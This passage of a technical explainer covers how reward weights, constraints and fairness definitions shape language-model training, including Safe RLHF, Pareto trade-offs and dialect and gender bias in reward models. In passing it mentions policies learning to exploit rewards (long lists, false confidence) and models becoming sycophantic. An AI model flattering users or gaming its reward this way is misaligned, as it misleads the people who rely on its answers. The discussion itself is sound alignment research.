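| 0.3 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 98% |

Nearly all the change happens between weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The effect of a given weight also depends on the starting model. If the reference policy gave the frank response a probability of only 1%, equal weights would leave it at 1%, and the two responses would become equally likely only at a weight of about 0.73.

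*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a task with two rewards, one of them for safety. The prompt asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 produced almost the same response as weights of 0 and 1, while weights of about 0.7 and 0.3 produced a response that differed from those at both extremes.

Evenly spaced reward weights tend to produce models with unevenly spaced scores. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for faithfulness to the post. When they spaced the weights evenly, the largest gap between neighbouring models' scores was about six times the smallest. Their method measures these gaps, moves the weights towards the wide ones and continues training. This cut the ratio to about three, although the figure varied a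 lot between test batches.

### Floors and multipliers

Designers who know what result they need can state it directly as a constraint. *Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced the best-known version for language models. It uses separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, fitting a reward model r to the former and a cost model c to the latter. The policy then has to

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d,

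where d is the highest average cost the designers accept. (A ceiling on harm is the same thing as a floor on safety.) To train on this, the method turns it into a single objective, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes as

E[r(x, y) − λ · (c(x, y) − d)].

A KL penalty applies as usual. The multiplier λ starts at zero or above, and training keeps adjusting it:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (average cost − d)).

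If the limit is 0.10, the average cost is 0.30 and the step size η is 1, λ rises by 0.20. It keeps rising until the average cost falls to the limit. When the average cost is below the limit, λ shrinks, and if it reaches zero, training optimizes the policy for helpfulness alone.

For any given λ this objective is an ordinary weighted sum, because λd is a constant. The constraint amounts to a search for the weight that designers would otherwise have to guess. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, put both methods into one formula. Some objectives have fixed weights wₖ, while others have floors bⱼ and multipliers λⱼ that training adjusts:

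sum of wₖ · rₖ(x, y) + sum of λⱼ · (rⱼ(x, y) − bⱼ).

A floor on a reward makes sense only if the scale has a meaningful zero, and comparisons alone leave a reward model's zero point arbitrary. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes how to set the zero point by training the cost model on both comparisons and labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, so that a cost above zero means unsafe. Li and colleagues fit their constrained rewards to comparisons only, so a floor on such a reward would be hard to interpret. Yes/no criteria avoid this problem because a limit such as "at most 1% of replies omit the urgent-care advice" means the same thing for every model.

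Multipliers can also overshoot. Li and colleagues explain why with a game in which one player changes x to raise the product xy while the other changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take steps of 0.1 at the same time, they circle this point and drift about 0.5% further from it with each step, so they are 64% further away after 100 steps. The average over a long run does settle in problems of this kind, but developers release the last policy, not the average. The game has no KL penalty, which would damp the swings, so it illustrates a risk rather than a typical run. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) also reports that multiplier methods often enforce constraints weakly or oscillate, and proposes an algorithm that keeps secondary objectives above adjustable thresholds.

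Li and colleagues' remedy corrects each update with a prediction of the next one. They prove that the last policy then converges to the best one if training can set the probability of every response freely, and comes close to it if the policy is a neural network. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every floor. If none does, the multiplier for an unreachable floor keeps growing, so designers should check that their floors are compatible before a long training run.

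### Does a weighted sum miss good compromises?

A standard objection to fixed weights is that they can't reach every point on the Pareto front. Take three models with these scores on two objectives:

| Model | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Total at w = 0.3 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
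| C | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

B is the balanced choice, and neither A nor C beats it on both objectives. But no weights select B, because its weighted total is always 0.68 and at least one of A and C always scores 0.70 or more. The designer can select B by requiring at least 0.65 on objective 2 and then maximising objective 1. A fails that requirement, and B beats C on objective 1 by 0.68 to 0.50.

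The usual reply is that a language model can choose at random between policies. Tossing a coin between A and C for each prompt gives average scores of 0.70 and 0.70, which beats B on both objectives. B is no longer the best choice under the floor either, because sending 62.5% of prompts to A and the rest to C gives averages of 0.75 and 0.65, which meets the floor and beats B on objective 1. Once mixtures count as options, B isn't on the front. Jiang and colleagues give the general result that, under some technical conditions, every point on the front is optimal for some choice of weights if policies can be randomised and the objectives include a KL penalty. This result applies to ideal policies, which a real training run may not reach.

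The reply works if only the averages matter, as they might for tone or length, but not if each answer has to meet the requirement. Suppose objective 2 is safety, and every answer from A scores 0.50. In the mixture that meets the floor on average, 62.5% of users get an answer below it, and the safer answers given to other users don't help them. The constraint in Safe RLHF has the same weakness, because it also limits an average.

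Designers can solve this by changing what they average. They count a failure whenever an answer scores below 0.65 on objective 2, and subtract λ from the reward for each failure. A now scores 0.90 − λ, B scores 0.68 and C scores 0.50. Any λ above 0.22 selects B, and no mixture does better. A weighted sum can therefore find the balanced model if the score represents the requirement on each answer. The same change makes a constraint meaningful, since designers can then limit the share of answers that fail.

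Later work has moved in this direction. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* defines safety for each prompt and response rather than on average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists two further successors to Safe RLHF, one that requires the constraint to hold with high confidence and the other that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

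### Weights that change during training

A multiplier is one kind of changing weight. Other methods change the weights without a set minimum to aim for and are harder to get right. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts at Alibaba to train a medical assistant on rewards for correctness, usefulness, user feedback and formatting. The team first put all the scores on a common scale, using averages and standard deviations measured before training.

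Their first rule tried to make all K rewards contribute equally. A reward's contribution is its weight times its average score, as a share of the total, and the rule was

new λₖ = λₖ − α · (contribution of reward k − 1/K).

If formatting averages 0.9 and reasoning averages 0.3, both with a weight of 1, their contributions are 75% and 25%, so with α = 0.4 the weights become 0.9 and 1.1. The rule reduces the weight of the objective the model does well on, whether or not the model can yet improve on the other. In the medical runs, the scores followed a sawtooth pattern, and the reward for image searches collapsed late in training. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a cycle. Formatting was easy to learn, so it lost weight and the model began to forget it, while the extra weight on reasoning mostly amplified noise. When formatting got worse, its weight rose and the cycle began again.

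The replacement multiplies a base weight by three factors and keeps the result within set limits:

- Difficulty is exp(α · max(0, target − average score)), so a reward counts for more while the model is below its target.
- Pessimism is exp(β · max(0, 0.5 − average confidence)), where confidence is the reward converted to a probability. (This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)
- Redundancy is 1 / (1 + the sum of the absolute correlations with the other rewards), so near-duplicates count for less.

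The difficulty factor avoids the worst fault of the first rule, because a reward that reaches its target keeps its base weight. The other two factors are open to question. Xu and colleagues introduced the pessimism factor to catch rare but fatal errors, but it depends on the average confidence over a batch. If 95% of responses have a confidence of 0.9 and 5% have a confidence of 0.1, the average is 0.86 and the factor stays at 1. The redundancy factor ignores the sign of a correlation, so two strongly conflicting rewards lose weight just as two duplicates would, which seems wrong for helpfulness and safety.

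Another option is to keep the weights and correct the individual updates. Suppose a model has two parameters, and helpfulness rises fastest in the direction (4, 0) while safety rises fastest in the direction (−1, 1). With equal weights the update goes in the direction (1.5, 0.5), which raises helpfulness but lowers safety. A step in the direction (1, 2) would raise both. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, start from the weighted update and add a correction that favours the objective improving least. Without a limit, such a correction can push too far towards an objective the designer cares little about, so they cap each objective's share of the correction at its weight. On summarisation and safety tasks, models from three families reached better compromises than with earlier methods that train directly on comparisons. Chen and colleagues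 also prove that training can settle only where the original weighted loss is stationary, so the weights still define the objective, although the correction may help training reach a better solution.

### Producing several models and choosing later

Designers can also put off the decision. *Rewarded soups* (2023) proposed fine-tuning one copy of a model on each reward and then averaging the copies' parameters:

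θ = λ · θ₁ + (1 − λ) · θ₂.

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of parameters, and λ is a mixing proportion that anyone can change without training the model further. Part of the motivation was political, to serve diverse opinions and limit the influence of a few people over everyone's model.

Averaging two models' parameters does not guarantee that their scores will average too, as they would if each answer came from one of the two models at random. *Rewarded soups* reports good results from parameter averaging on several large tasks, but averaging did badly in Jiang and colleagues' Reddit experiment. They measured hypervolume, roughly the area of score combinations that at least one model in a set can match or beat. The averaged models reached 0.75, compared with 3.76 for models trained separately at evenly spaced weights. The model had only half a billion parameters and the training budget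 was small, which may have hurt averaging in particular. A designer who wants to use averaging should test a few averaged models against separately trained ones.

Kim and colleagues instead look for a small portfolio of models that includes, for any weights, at least one whose total is close to the best achievable. Their algorithm lists many candidate weightings but produces a new model only where the existing ones might not be good enough. It can skip many candidates because the best achievable total at a point between two weightings can't lie above the straight line joining their best totals. In the three-model example, suppose the search has already found best totals of 0.90 at w = 1 and 0.70 at w = 0.5. The best total at w = 0.75 is then at most 0.80, which Model A already reaches, so the algorithm doesn't need to produce another model there.

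| Task | Objectives | Candidate weightings | Models produced | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 13 | 6 to 13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| General assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 4 | 14,911 | 11 to 12 | 5 |

The savings are small with two objectives and very large with four. In the safety and assistant tasks, the "models" were settings of a method that steers a model while it generates text, so they needed no separate training runs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also leaves the model's parameters unchanged and sets the balance between reward and cost during generation.

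A portfolio that covers all the possible weights can still miss compromises that someone might want. In the example, either A or C is optimal for every choice of weights, so a portfolio could consist of just those two, with no balanced model. If the portfolio has no model near the middle, one is worth adding by hand. Adjustable models also raise the question of who may adjust them. If users can set the weight on safety to zero, a safety floor that held in testing is no longer guaranteed.

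### Experiments with changed weights

The best evidence that designers can adjust one objective without disturbing the rest comes from Gaebler and colleagues, whose 89 active criteria and fitted weights served as the starting reward. To change the balance they added terms to it:

new reward = old reward + (β_lean / 2) · σ_pol · (conservative argument − liberal argument) + β_help · σ_harm · (sum of four helpfulness scores).

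The two σ terms are the standard deviations of the old reward on political questions and on harmful requests, so a setting of 1 is large enough to matter in either case. Each task had 1,000 training prompts, and the reward was used to select the best of a few prepared responses to each prompt. For a harmful request, these were typically two responses from an existing dataset, a toned-down version of the more harmful of those two, and a refusal. Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS then underwent supervised fine-tuning on the selected responses, and another model judged their new answers.

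Raising the weight on helpfulness made all three models more helpful and more harmful, even on kinds of harmful request absent from their training data. Gaebler and colleagues had kept only prompts for which people judged the more helpful response to be less safe, so the two objectives were bound to conflict. The experiment shows that changing the weight can adjust the balance between helpfulness and safety on requests like these, but not that extra helpfulness causes harm on ordinary ones.

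Political lean could be adjusted largely independently of the other objectives. Across 2,000 questions on 25 topics, changing β_lean shifted the models' lean over a range about as wide as that among existing models, while harmfulness barely changed. The shift carried over to seven topics kept out of training. However, putting more weight on helpfulness pushed some models towards liberal answers, especially Gemma when the weight on conservative argument was high. Scores on tests of knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable, although some of the trained models did worse than the originals.

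The reward fitted to Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy an unintended positive weight. To correct this, Gaebler and colleagues penalized both sycophancy and contradicting the user for show. They then asked each model to rate a text out of five, once after the user had said they liked it and once after they had said they disliked it. Larger penalties greatly reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The models had trained on poems and mathematical solutions, but the improvement extended to written arguments.

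One setting made the penalty infinite, so the reward ranked responses by least sycophancy first and used everything else only to break ties. Some of the gap still remained. Gaebler and colleagues attribute this partly to grading errors, since a response with a wrongly low sycophancy score wins however heavy the penalty is. Any floor has the same problem, because training can enforce it only on the measured score.

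The main limit of these experiments is that they did not use reinforcement learning. The reward only chose among existing responses, so the policy could not learn to produce new ones that exploit it, and a badly chosen weight could at worst select the worst response in the pool. Under reinforcement learning, the policy can learn to produce long lists or false confidence because a larger weight on helpfulness rewards them, and Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether their adjustments would stay as precise. Each setting also had only one training run. The experiments are good evidence that named weights let designers control what a reward selects, but weaker evidence about what a policy does after thousands of steps of training against that reward.

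### A procedure for choosing weights

Because weights predict behaviour so poorly, designers should choose between trained models and treat the weights as a way of producing them.

1. Fix the floors that nobody may trade away, and decide for each whether it applies to an average or to every answer. In the fever example, a floor might be that at least 99% of replies about babies under three months include the urgent-care advice.
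2. Put the remaining scores on a common scale, then train models at several weights with the same data and settings. Start with the extremes and a few points between them.
3. Measure each model's new responses with something other than the training reward, such as expert judgement or a different grader. Remove the models that break a floor and those that another model beats on everything.
4. Plot the rest, and add runs where the gaps are wide.
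5. Read responses from the models that remain, choose one, and record who chose it, which alternatives they saw and why they preferred this one.

Suppose a sweep between completeness and conciseness gives these invented results:

| Weight on completeness | Replies with urgent-care advice | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 99.5% | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 0.71 | 0.74 |
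| 0.7 | 99.5% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 96.8% | 0.84 | 0.41 |

The last model falls below the floor, so it is excluded however complete its answers are. The model at 0.7 is worse than the one at 0.5 on both completeness and conciseness, so it is excluded too, unless a repeat run shows that the difference was chance. The models at 0.1 and 0.3 are nearly the same, and the widest gap is between 0.3 and 0.5, so the designer would learn more from a run at 0.4 than from one at 0.2.

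The designer also needs enough test replies to show that a model meets a floor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. For a yes/no floor, if a model gives the urgent-care advice in all of 300 independent test replies, the designer can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. If it fails 8 times in 1,000, the true failure rate could still be about 1.4%, so an observed pass rate of 99.2% is not enough to show that the model meets a 99% floor.

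Designers should repeat the sweep when they add a reward signal, even one with a small weight, because the new signal changes how much the others count. OpenAI suspected this kind of effect in the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic.

Data can help estimate people's existing priorities. Xu and colleagues tested several sets of rubric weights against human judgements of pairs of medical answers. Doubling the weights on essential points and dangerous errors raised the ratio of correctly to incorrectly ranked pairs from about 2:1 to 3:1. These weights make the rubric agree better with the judges, but the judges may be wrong about what matters, as Gemma was about sycophancy.

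Choosing among the models left at the end of a sweep requires a value judgment. Each model on a Pareto front is better than its neighbours on some objective, so the front doesn't identify a best model. Equal weights are no more neutral than any others, because their effect depends on how the scores were scaled. Gaebler and colleagues say that neither constitutions nor preference data settle whose values a model should reflect. In the fever example, a more cautious assistant would catch more serious infections but send more healthy babies to hospital at night. A trial could estimate both numbers, but people have to decide how many needless trips are worth one infection caught early, and parents, doctors and the company that runs the assistant may well disagree.

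## Making the reward fair across groups of people

A reward can balance its objectives well on average and still serve some people worse than others. Suppose the fever assistant's reward includes a preference model fitted to parents' choices between replies. The model may predict mothers' choices better than fathers', or rank the same two replies differently when the parent writes in another dialect. And if most parents want two-line replies while a minority want every step explained, it will favour two-line replies for everyone.

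These faults raise three questions that need separate checks, because a reward can pass one check and fail the others. The questions are how well the reward agrees with each group's preferences, whether it treats equivalent text and equivalent people alike, and whose preferences it averages.

### What each definition of fairness equalises

Most definitions of fairness in machine learning were written for yes/no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group. Equalised odds requires the same error rates in every group, meaning the share of creditworthy applicants who are refused and the share of applicants who would default but are approved. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group.

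*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adapts all three to reward models, in a method called FARO. The method treats each labelled comparison as a yes/no problem of whether the model ranks the labeller's preferred response higher. The model gives the labeller's choice a Bradley–Terry probability p. S is the group, and Y is 1 if the model ranks the pair correctly and 0 if it doesn't. U is an attribute that may legitimately affect the answer, such as a pupil's age in a tutoring app. Each definition limits how much an average of p can differ between any two groups.

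| Name in FARO | Average that must match across groups | What it equalises |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | E[p given S] | Agreement with the labels |
| Equalised odds | E[p given S and Y], for Y = 1 and Y = 0 | Confidence on correctly ranked pairs and, separately, on wrongly ranked ones |
| Counterfactual fairness | E[p given S and U] | Agreement with the labels at each value of U |

FARO's versions of these fairness criteria are narrower than their names suggest. In lending, parity compares approval rates across groups, regardless of who deserved approval. In FARO, the labeller's choice always counts as the right answer, so parity means equal agreement with the labels. The counterfactual version compares different people who share an attribute, so it doesn't test whether the reward would treat one person differently if their group changed.

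FARO's equalised odds does not measure how often the model is right. Suppose p averages 0.8 on correctly ranked pairs and 0.3 on wrongly ranked pairs in each of two groups. The equalised-odds gap is then zero, even if the model ranks 90% of the first group's pairs correctly and only 60% of the second's. Average agreement in that case is 0.75 for the first group and 0.60 for the second.

Requiring a reward model to agree equally well with each group's labels does not correct a bias that the groups share. If male and female labellers both prefer replies that steer women towards nursing and men towards engineering, a reward model that matches 85% of each group's choices satisfies parity, but a policy trained on it will still learn to stereotype.

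### Training a reward model under a fairness constraint

FARO adds the fairness gaps to the Bradley–Terry loss, each with its own multiplier λ, as in Safe RLHF. Training goes through these steps:

1. Set every λ to zero and fit the reward model.
2. Calculate the average p for each group and compare it with that of one reference group.
3. Raise λ for each gap above its tolerance and lower it for each gap below, keeping λ between zero and a fixed cap.
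4. Fit the reward model again from a new random start, using the new multipliers.
5. Repeat, then average the parameters from all the rounds.

The constraint uses the probability p because a count of correct rankings usually stays the same when the parameters change slightly, so it wouldn't show how to adjust them during training. Comparing each group with a reference group also takes fewer comparisons than comparing every pair. Three genders and three kinds of employment status make nine groups, which require eight comparisons instead of 36. However, the guarantee is looser, because two groups that are each within 2 points of the reference group can still differ from each other by 4.

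Choi and colleagues first tested the method on ACSEmployment, a census dataset for predicting whether a person has a job. The table below includes a post-processed model, whose decisions were adjusted after training.

| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap | Counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.877 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 0.062 |
| Post-processed | 0.879 | 0.026 | 0.109 | 0.063 |
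| FARO, parity | 0.889 | 0.007 | 0.111 | 0.047 |
| FARO, equalised odds | 0.884 | 0.012 | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| FARO, counterfactual | 0.884 | 0.018 | 0.105 | 0.042 |

The parity constraint removed about four fifths of the parity gap without reducing accuracy. Accuracy rose from 0.877 to 0.889, but this rise is too small to count as a gain because it is less than the unconstrained model's reported spread of 0.019. The constraint barely changed the equalised-odds gap, which went from 0.112 to 0.111. The equalised-odds results are weaker evidence, because the spread of the unconstrained model's gap, 0.132, is larger than the gap itself.

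For the language-model tests, Choi and colleagues fitted rewards to PRISM, whose labels come with details about the people who gave them. They then used each reward to choose answers on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes. Its ambiguous questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the right choice is "unknown". With the parity constraint, the bias score on these questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma-2-2B, from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi-3-Mini and from 11.4 to 9.1 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on the same questions fell by 0.7 points for Gemma and rose for the other two. The equalised-odds version reduced bias the least on all three models, perhaps because that definition is a weak requirement.

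The comparison was with the original language models, not with rewards fitted to PRISM without a constraint, so some of the improvement may come from the PRISM data. Another test used the rewards to choose among ten sampled responses. Toxicity fell a great deal for Gemma but by less than 10% for the other two models. Lower toxicity is desirable, but it doesn't show that the models treat groups equally.

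These tests used the reward only to choose among answers, so the claim that a fair reward produces a fair policy rests on proofs with strong assumptions. One proof assumes that a smaller gap in the reward always leads to a smaller gap in the policy. But a reward can agree equally well with two groups on the labelled pairs and still overrate some other kind of response for one of them, and training may push the policy toward that response. Another result limits the policy's gap to √(2 · KL) more than the reference policy's. At a KL divergence of 0.5 this allows an increase of 1, the largest gap possible, and a 100-token response reaches 0.5 if the divergence averages 0.005 per token. The guarantee for the reward itself assumes a convex problem, but fitting a neural network is not convex. Designers who use the method should measure the group gaps of the final policy directly.

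### Why the definitions conflict

The example with averages of 0.8 and 0.3 also shows why one reward often can't meet every definition. When both groups have the same averages on right and wrong rankings,

parity gap = (0.8 − 0.3) × (difference in the share of pairs ranked correctly).

The first factor can't be zero, because p is above 0.5 for a correct ranking and below 0.5 for a wrong one. FARO's parity and equalised odds can therefore both hold exactly only if the model ranks pairs with the same accuracy for every group. If one group's labels are noisier, no model can predict them as well as the other group's, so the only way to equalise accuracy is to do worse on the cleaner labels.

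The ordinary definitions conflict in the same way when an assistant makes decisions about people. Suppose two groups each have 100 job applicants, of whom 50 are qualified in group A and 20 in group B. An assistant recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. It recommends 45 people from A and 24 from B, which violates parity. The gap of 21 points is (0.8 − 0.1) × (0.5 − 0.2), and it disappears only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people or the assistant recommends qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate. Recommendations are also less reliable for group B, where 67% of those recommended are qualified, compared with 89% in A. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in 2017, and Choi and colleagues cite it as a reason to allow small gaps instead of requiring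 none.

Two groups can also have equal agreement within every subgroup but different agreement overall. Suppose a reward agrees with 80% of labels on short questions and 60% on long ones, for men and women alike. If three quarters of the men's questions are short but only a quarter of the women's are, overall agreement is 75% for men and 65% for women. With question length as U, FARO's counterfactual gap is zero and its parity gap is 10 points. Whether this is unfair depends on why the women's questions are longer and whether the model ought to handle long questions better, and the formula can't determine either.

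Designers need to choose a definition of fairness that suits the use. Agreement by group is a sensible check on how well an assistant serves its users. Error rates matter more when the model screens applicants or moderates posts, provided the record of who was qualified or what was abusive is reliable.

### When fairness costs accuracy

Closing the accuracy gap between groups can lower average accuracy simply because one group is larger. In this invented example, the majority group makes up 80% of users, and the figures are the percentages of preferences that the reward model predicts correctly.

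| Reward | Majority | Minority | Average over users | Average over groups | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 85 | 75 | 83.0 | 80 | 10 |
| Constrained | 82 | 80 | 81.6 | 81 | 2 |
| Levelled down | 75 | 75 | 75.0 | 75 | 0 |

The constrained reward raises accuracy by five points for minority users and lowers it by three for majority users. With four majority users for every minority user, the average over users falls by 1.4 points. If each group counts equally, the average rises by one point instead. The loss attributed to fairness therefore depends partly on how designers choose to average. The last row has no gap between the groups, but its accuracy is lower for the majority and no higher for the minority, so designers should report each group's accuracy as well as the gap.

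A trade-off between groups is unavoidable only if the system is already on the Pareto front. If the reward model predicts the minority's preferences badly because it was trained on few of their comparisons, more data from them might raise their figure to 80 and leave the majority's at 85.

When stereotyped reasoning causes errors, removing it can improve both measures. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to score each step of another model's written reasoning for bias. They generated 255,000 reasoning steps from BBQ questions and had GPT-4o-mini label each one as biased or unbiased. The Fairness Reward Model is used when the system answers questions, not as a reward during training. The language model writes 32 separate chains of reasoning, and the reward model scores them. The final answer is chosen by a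 weighted vote, in which each chain's weight is proportional to exp(score/τ) and τ controls how much fairness counts.

For one defendant, reasoning that cited his race as a risk factor scored 0.70, and reasoning that ignored it scored 0.93. With τ = 0.2, the fairer reasoning got about three times the weight.

Hall and colleagues tried this on three tasks, using the ordinary definition of equalised odds. In predicting whether defendants would reoffend, the difference in false-positive rates between African American and white defendants fell by 25% to 75% with no loss of accuracy. In moderating online comments, gaps by religion and sexual orientation shrank by up to 40% and accuracy rose by about four points. In predicting occupations from biographies, gender gaps fell by more than 20%. An instruction to avoid bias sometimes narrowed the gaps too, but with a substantial loss of accuracy.

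These results show that fairness can improve without a loss of accuracy, although in comment moderation most of the bias remained. The fairness measures sometimes gave conflicting results. When a different model, Mistral-7B, predicted reoffending, weighting by fairness reduced the equalised-odds gap but increased the difference in true-positive rates compared with a plain majority vote.

The scores are also crude. GPT-4o-mini matched human labels on 75% of steps, while humans agreed with each other on 88%, and it sometimes flagged a step merely for naming a group. Because the Fairness Reward Model averages over steps, it gave nearly identical scores (0.744 and 0.745) to reasoning that mentioned a racial stereotype but relied mainly on other evidence and to reasoning that used the stereotype in its conclusion. A policy trained on these scores could learn to avoid mentioning race while still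 relying on it.

### Dialect and the limits of a single correction

Dialect studies test whether a reward treats equivalent text in different dialects alike. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 comparisons from a standard benchmark. They converted the prompts and both responses into African American Language, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. All 17 models were less accurate on the converted pairs. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

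The errors can affect safety. For a request in mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model scored a refusal higher than a reply that supplied a number. It scored the reply with the number higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

Evidence that the models penalise the dialect itself is less consistent. All 17 gave lower scores to the converted text than to the originals. But on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets and their mainstream English versions, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American Language significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. Some of the penalty on converted text may be for awkward writing, since reviewers rated the naturalness of text from one of the conversion tools at only 3 out of 5. The tweets are also an imperfect test, because they aren't replies to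 anything.

All 17 models also preferred replies in mainstream English to prompts in African American Language. It's not obvious that they should do otherwise. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. The people who speak a dialect should decide whether an assistant mirrors it, and they may disagree with each other.

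Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that the direction of the bias can change. Yang had ten reward models score the same correct answer to two versions of a reasoning problem, one in standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English. Positive figures below mean the answer received a higher reward with the standard version.

| Topic | Average difference in reward |
|---|---|
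| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

Every model's preference changed direction between topics, but the effects were small. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the average difference was +0.41 when its developer built the reward model on a base model and −0.19 when it used an instruction-tuned version. Scoring words in isolation didn't reveal the pattern, because words found only in dialect texts earned higher rewards than those found only in standard texts.

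No single correction can fix a bias that varies this much by topic. Adding 0.43 to every reward for a dialect prompt would remove the difference on algorithms, but it would widen the difference on logic from −0.08 to −0.51 and on planning from −0.14 to −0.57. Adding the average difference over the four topics, about 0.06, would leave most of the gap on algorithms. With any correction, developers would also have to measure the differences again whenever they changed the reward model.

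Such a bonus would not affect training anyway, because Yang compared rewards across two prompts, and adding a constant to the reward for every response to one prompt leaves the trained policy unchanged. The dialect matters for training only if it changes the ranking of responses to the same prompt or the gaps between their rewards. The falls in accuracy that Mire and colleagues measured are therefore more worrying than a difference in average score.

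Averages can hide bias in other ways. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) evaluated 27 reward models and found that the leading ones favoured text that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but favoured text that matched stereotypes about gender and profession. Because these biases cancelled, the total was near zero.

### Treating equivalent people alike

A fairness test for individuals changes who the prompt describes and keeps everything else the same. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. A widely used reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. The difference was larger for responses written for those prompts. This additional difference doesn't cancel in training, so it can teach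 the policy to write differently for different groups.

Reinforcement learning widened the differences. The starting model, trained to follow instructions on 10,000 prompts that never mentioned people, responded to the paired prompts in almost the same way. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, its responses were more helpful, but its yes/no decisions depended more on the person's race and gender.

The most successful remedy Demir and colleagues tried compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose a mother and a father each write that their baby has a fever.

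1. The policy writes a group of replies to each parent.
2. A program swaps the gendered words in the replies to the father, so that they address a mother.
3. The reward model scores both groups of replies under the mother's prompt. If the replies written for her average 2.0 and the others 1.4, the gap is 0.6.
4. The same comparison under the father's prompt gives a second gap, and training penalises both.

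Adding a constant to every reward under the mother's prompt leaves the gap at 0.6, so the reward's arbitrary zero point isn't counted as bias. The method matches only averages, so if one parent got firm advice and the other a fuller explanation, and both answers earned 2.0, the gap would be zero. The method produced the most even-handed open-ended answers of the five methods compared, and earned about as much reward on other prompts as ordinary training. But none of the remedies kept the model as even-handed as it had been at the start.

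Equal treatment is also wrong for some questions, such as those about medical risks that depend on sex. Demir and colleagues therefore labelled each pair by whether the answer should stay the same, should differ, or could do either, and applied the penalty only where it should stay the same. They acknowledge that these labels are value judgements that people could dispute.

### Keeping biased labels out of the reward

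When the labels carry a stereotype, limiting what the reward can represent may help more than equalising agreement. Gaebler and colleagues tested this with job recommendations. They gave the model descriptions of people, each with two openings, one in an occupation where at least 90% of workers are women and one where at most 10% are. They varied the name and pronouns and counted how often the model recommended the stereotypical job. A model unaffected by gender would recommend it half the time.

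They then corrupted the preference labels by reversing, with probability q, each label that favoured the less stereotypical job. About 55% of the original labels matched the stereotype, so q = 0.4 raises the share to roughly 73% and q = 1 raises it to 100%. They fitted five neural reward models and a rubric reward to the corrupted labels, used each reward to choose training responses, and fine-tuned language models on those responses.

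As q increased, stereotypical recommendations rose substantially with the neural rewards but changed little with the rubric reward. The pattern was similar for all three language models and also appeared in film recommendations, which were not in the training data.

The likely reason is that the rubric has no criterion for matching a stereotype, and its discrimination criterion can't directly favour one group. Bias could still enter through a criterion that happens to correlate with stereotypical answers, but here it mostly didn't. Forbidding weights with the wrong sign made little difference.

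But the comparison wasn't quite even. The neural models trained on 400 job comparisons, any of which could be corrupted. The rubric reward used 200 of those plus 600 uncorrupted rankings from tasks on politics, harm and sycophancy, which would have kept its weights more stable. A fairer test would fit the neural models to the same mixture. It would also help to inject a harmless preference, such as one for the better-paid job. If the rubric reward didn't learn that preference either, it would be resisting bias partly because it couldn't learn anything about which job to recommend.

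### Whose preferences the reward averages

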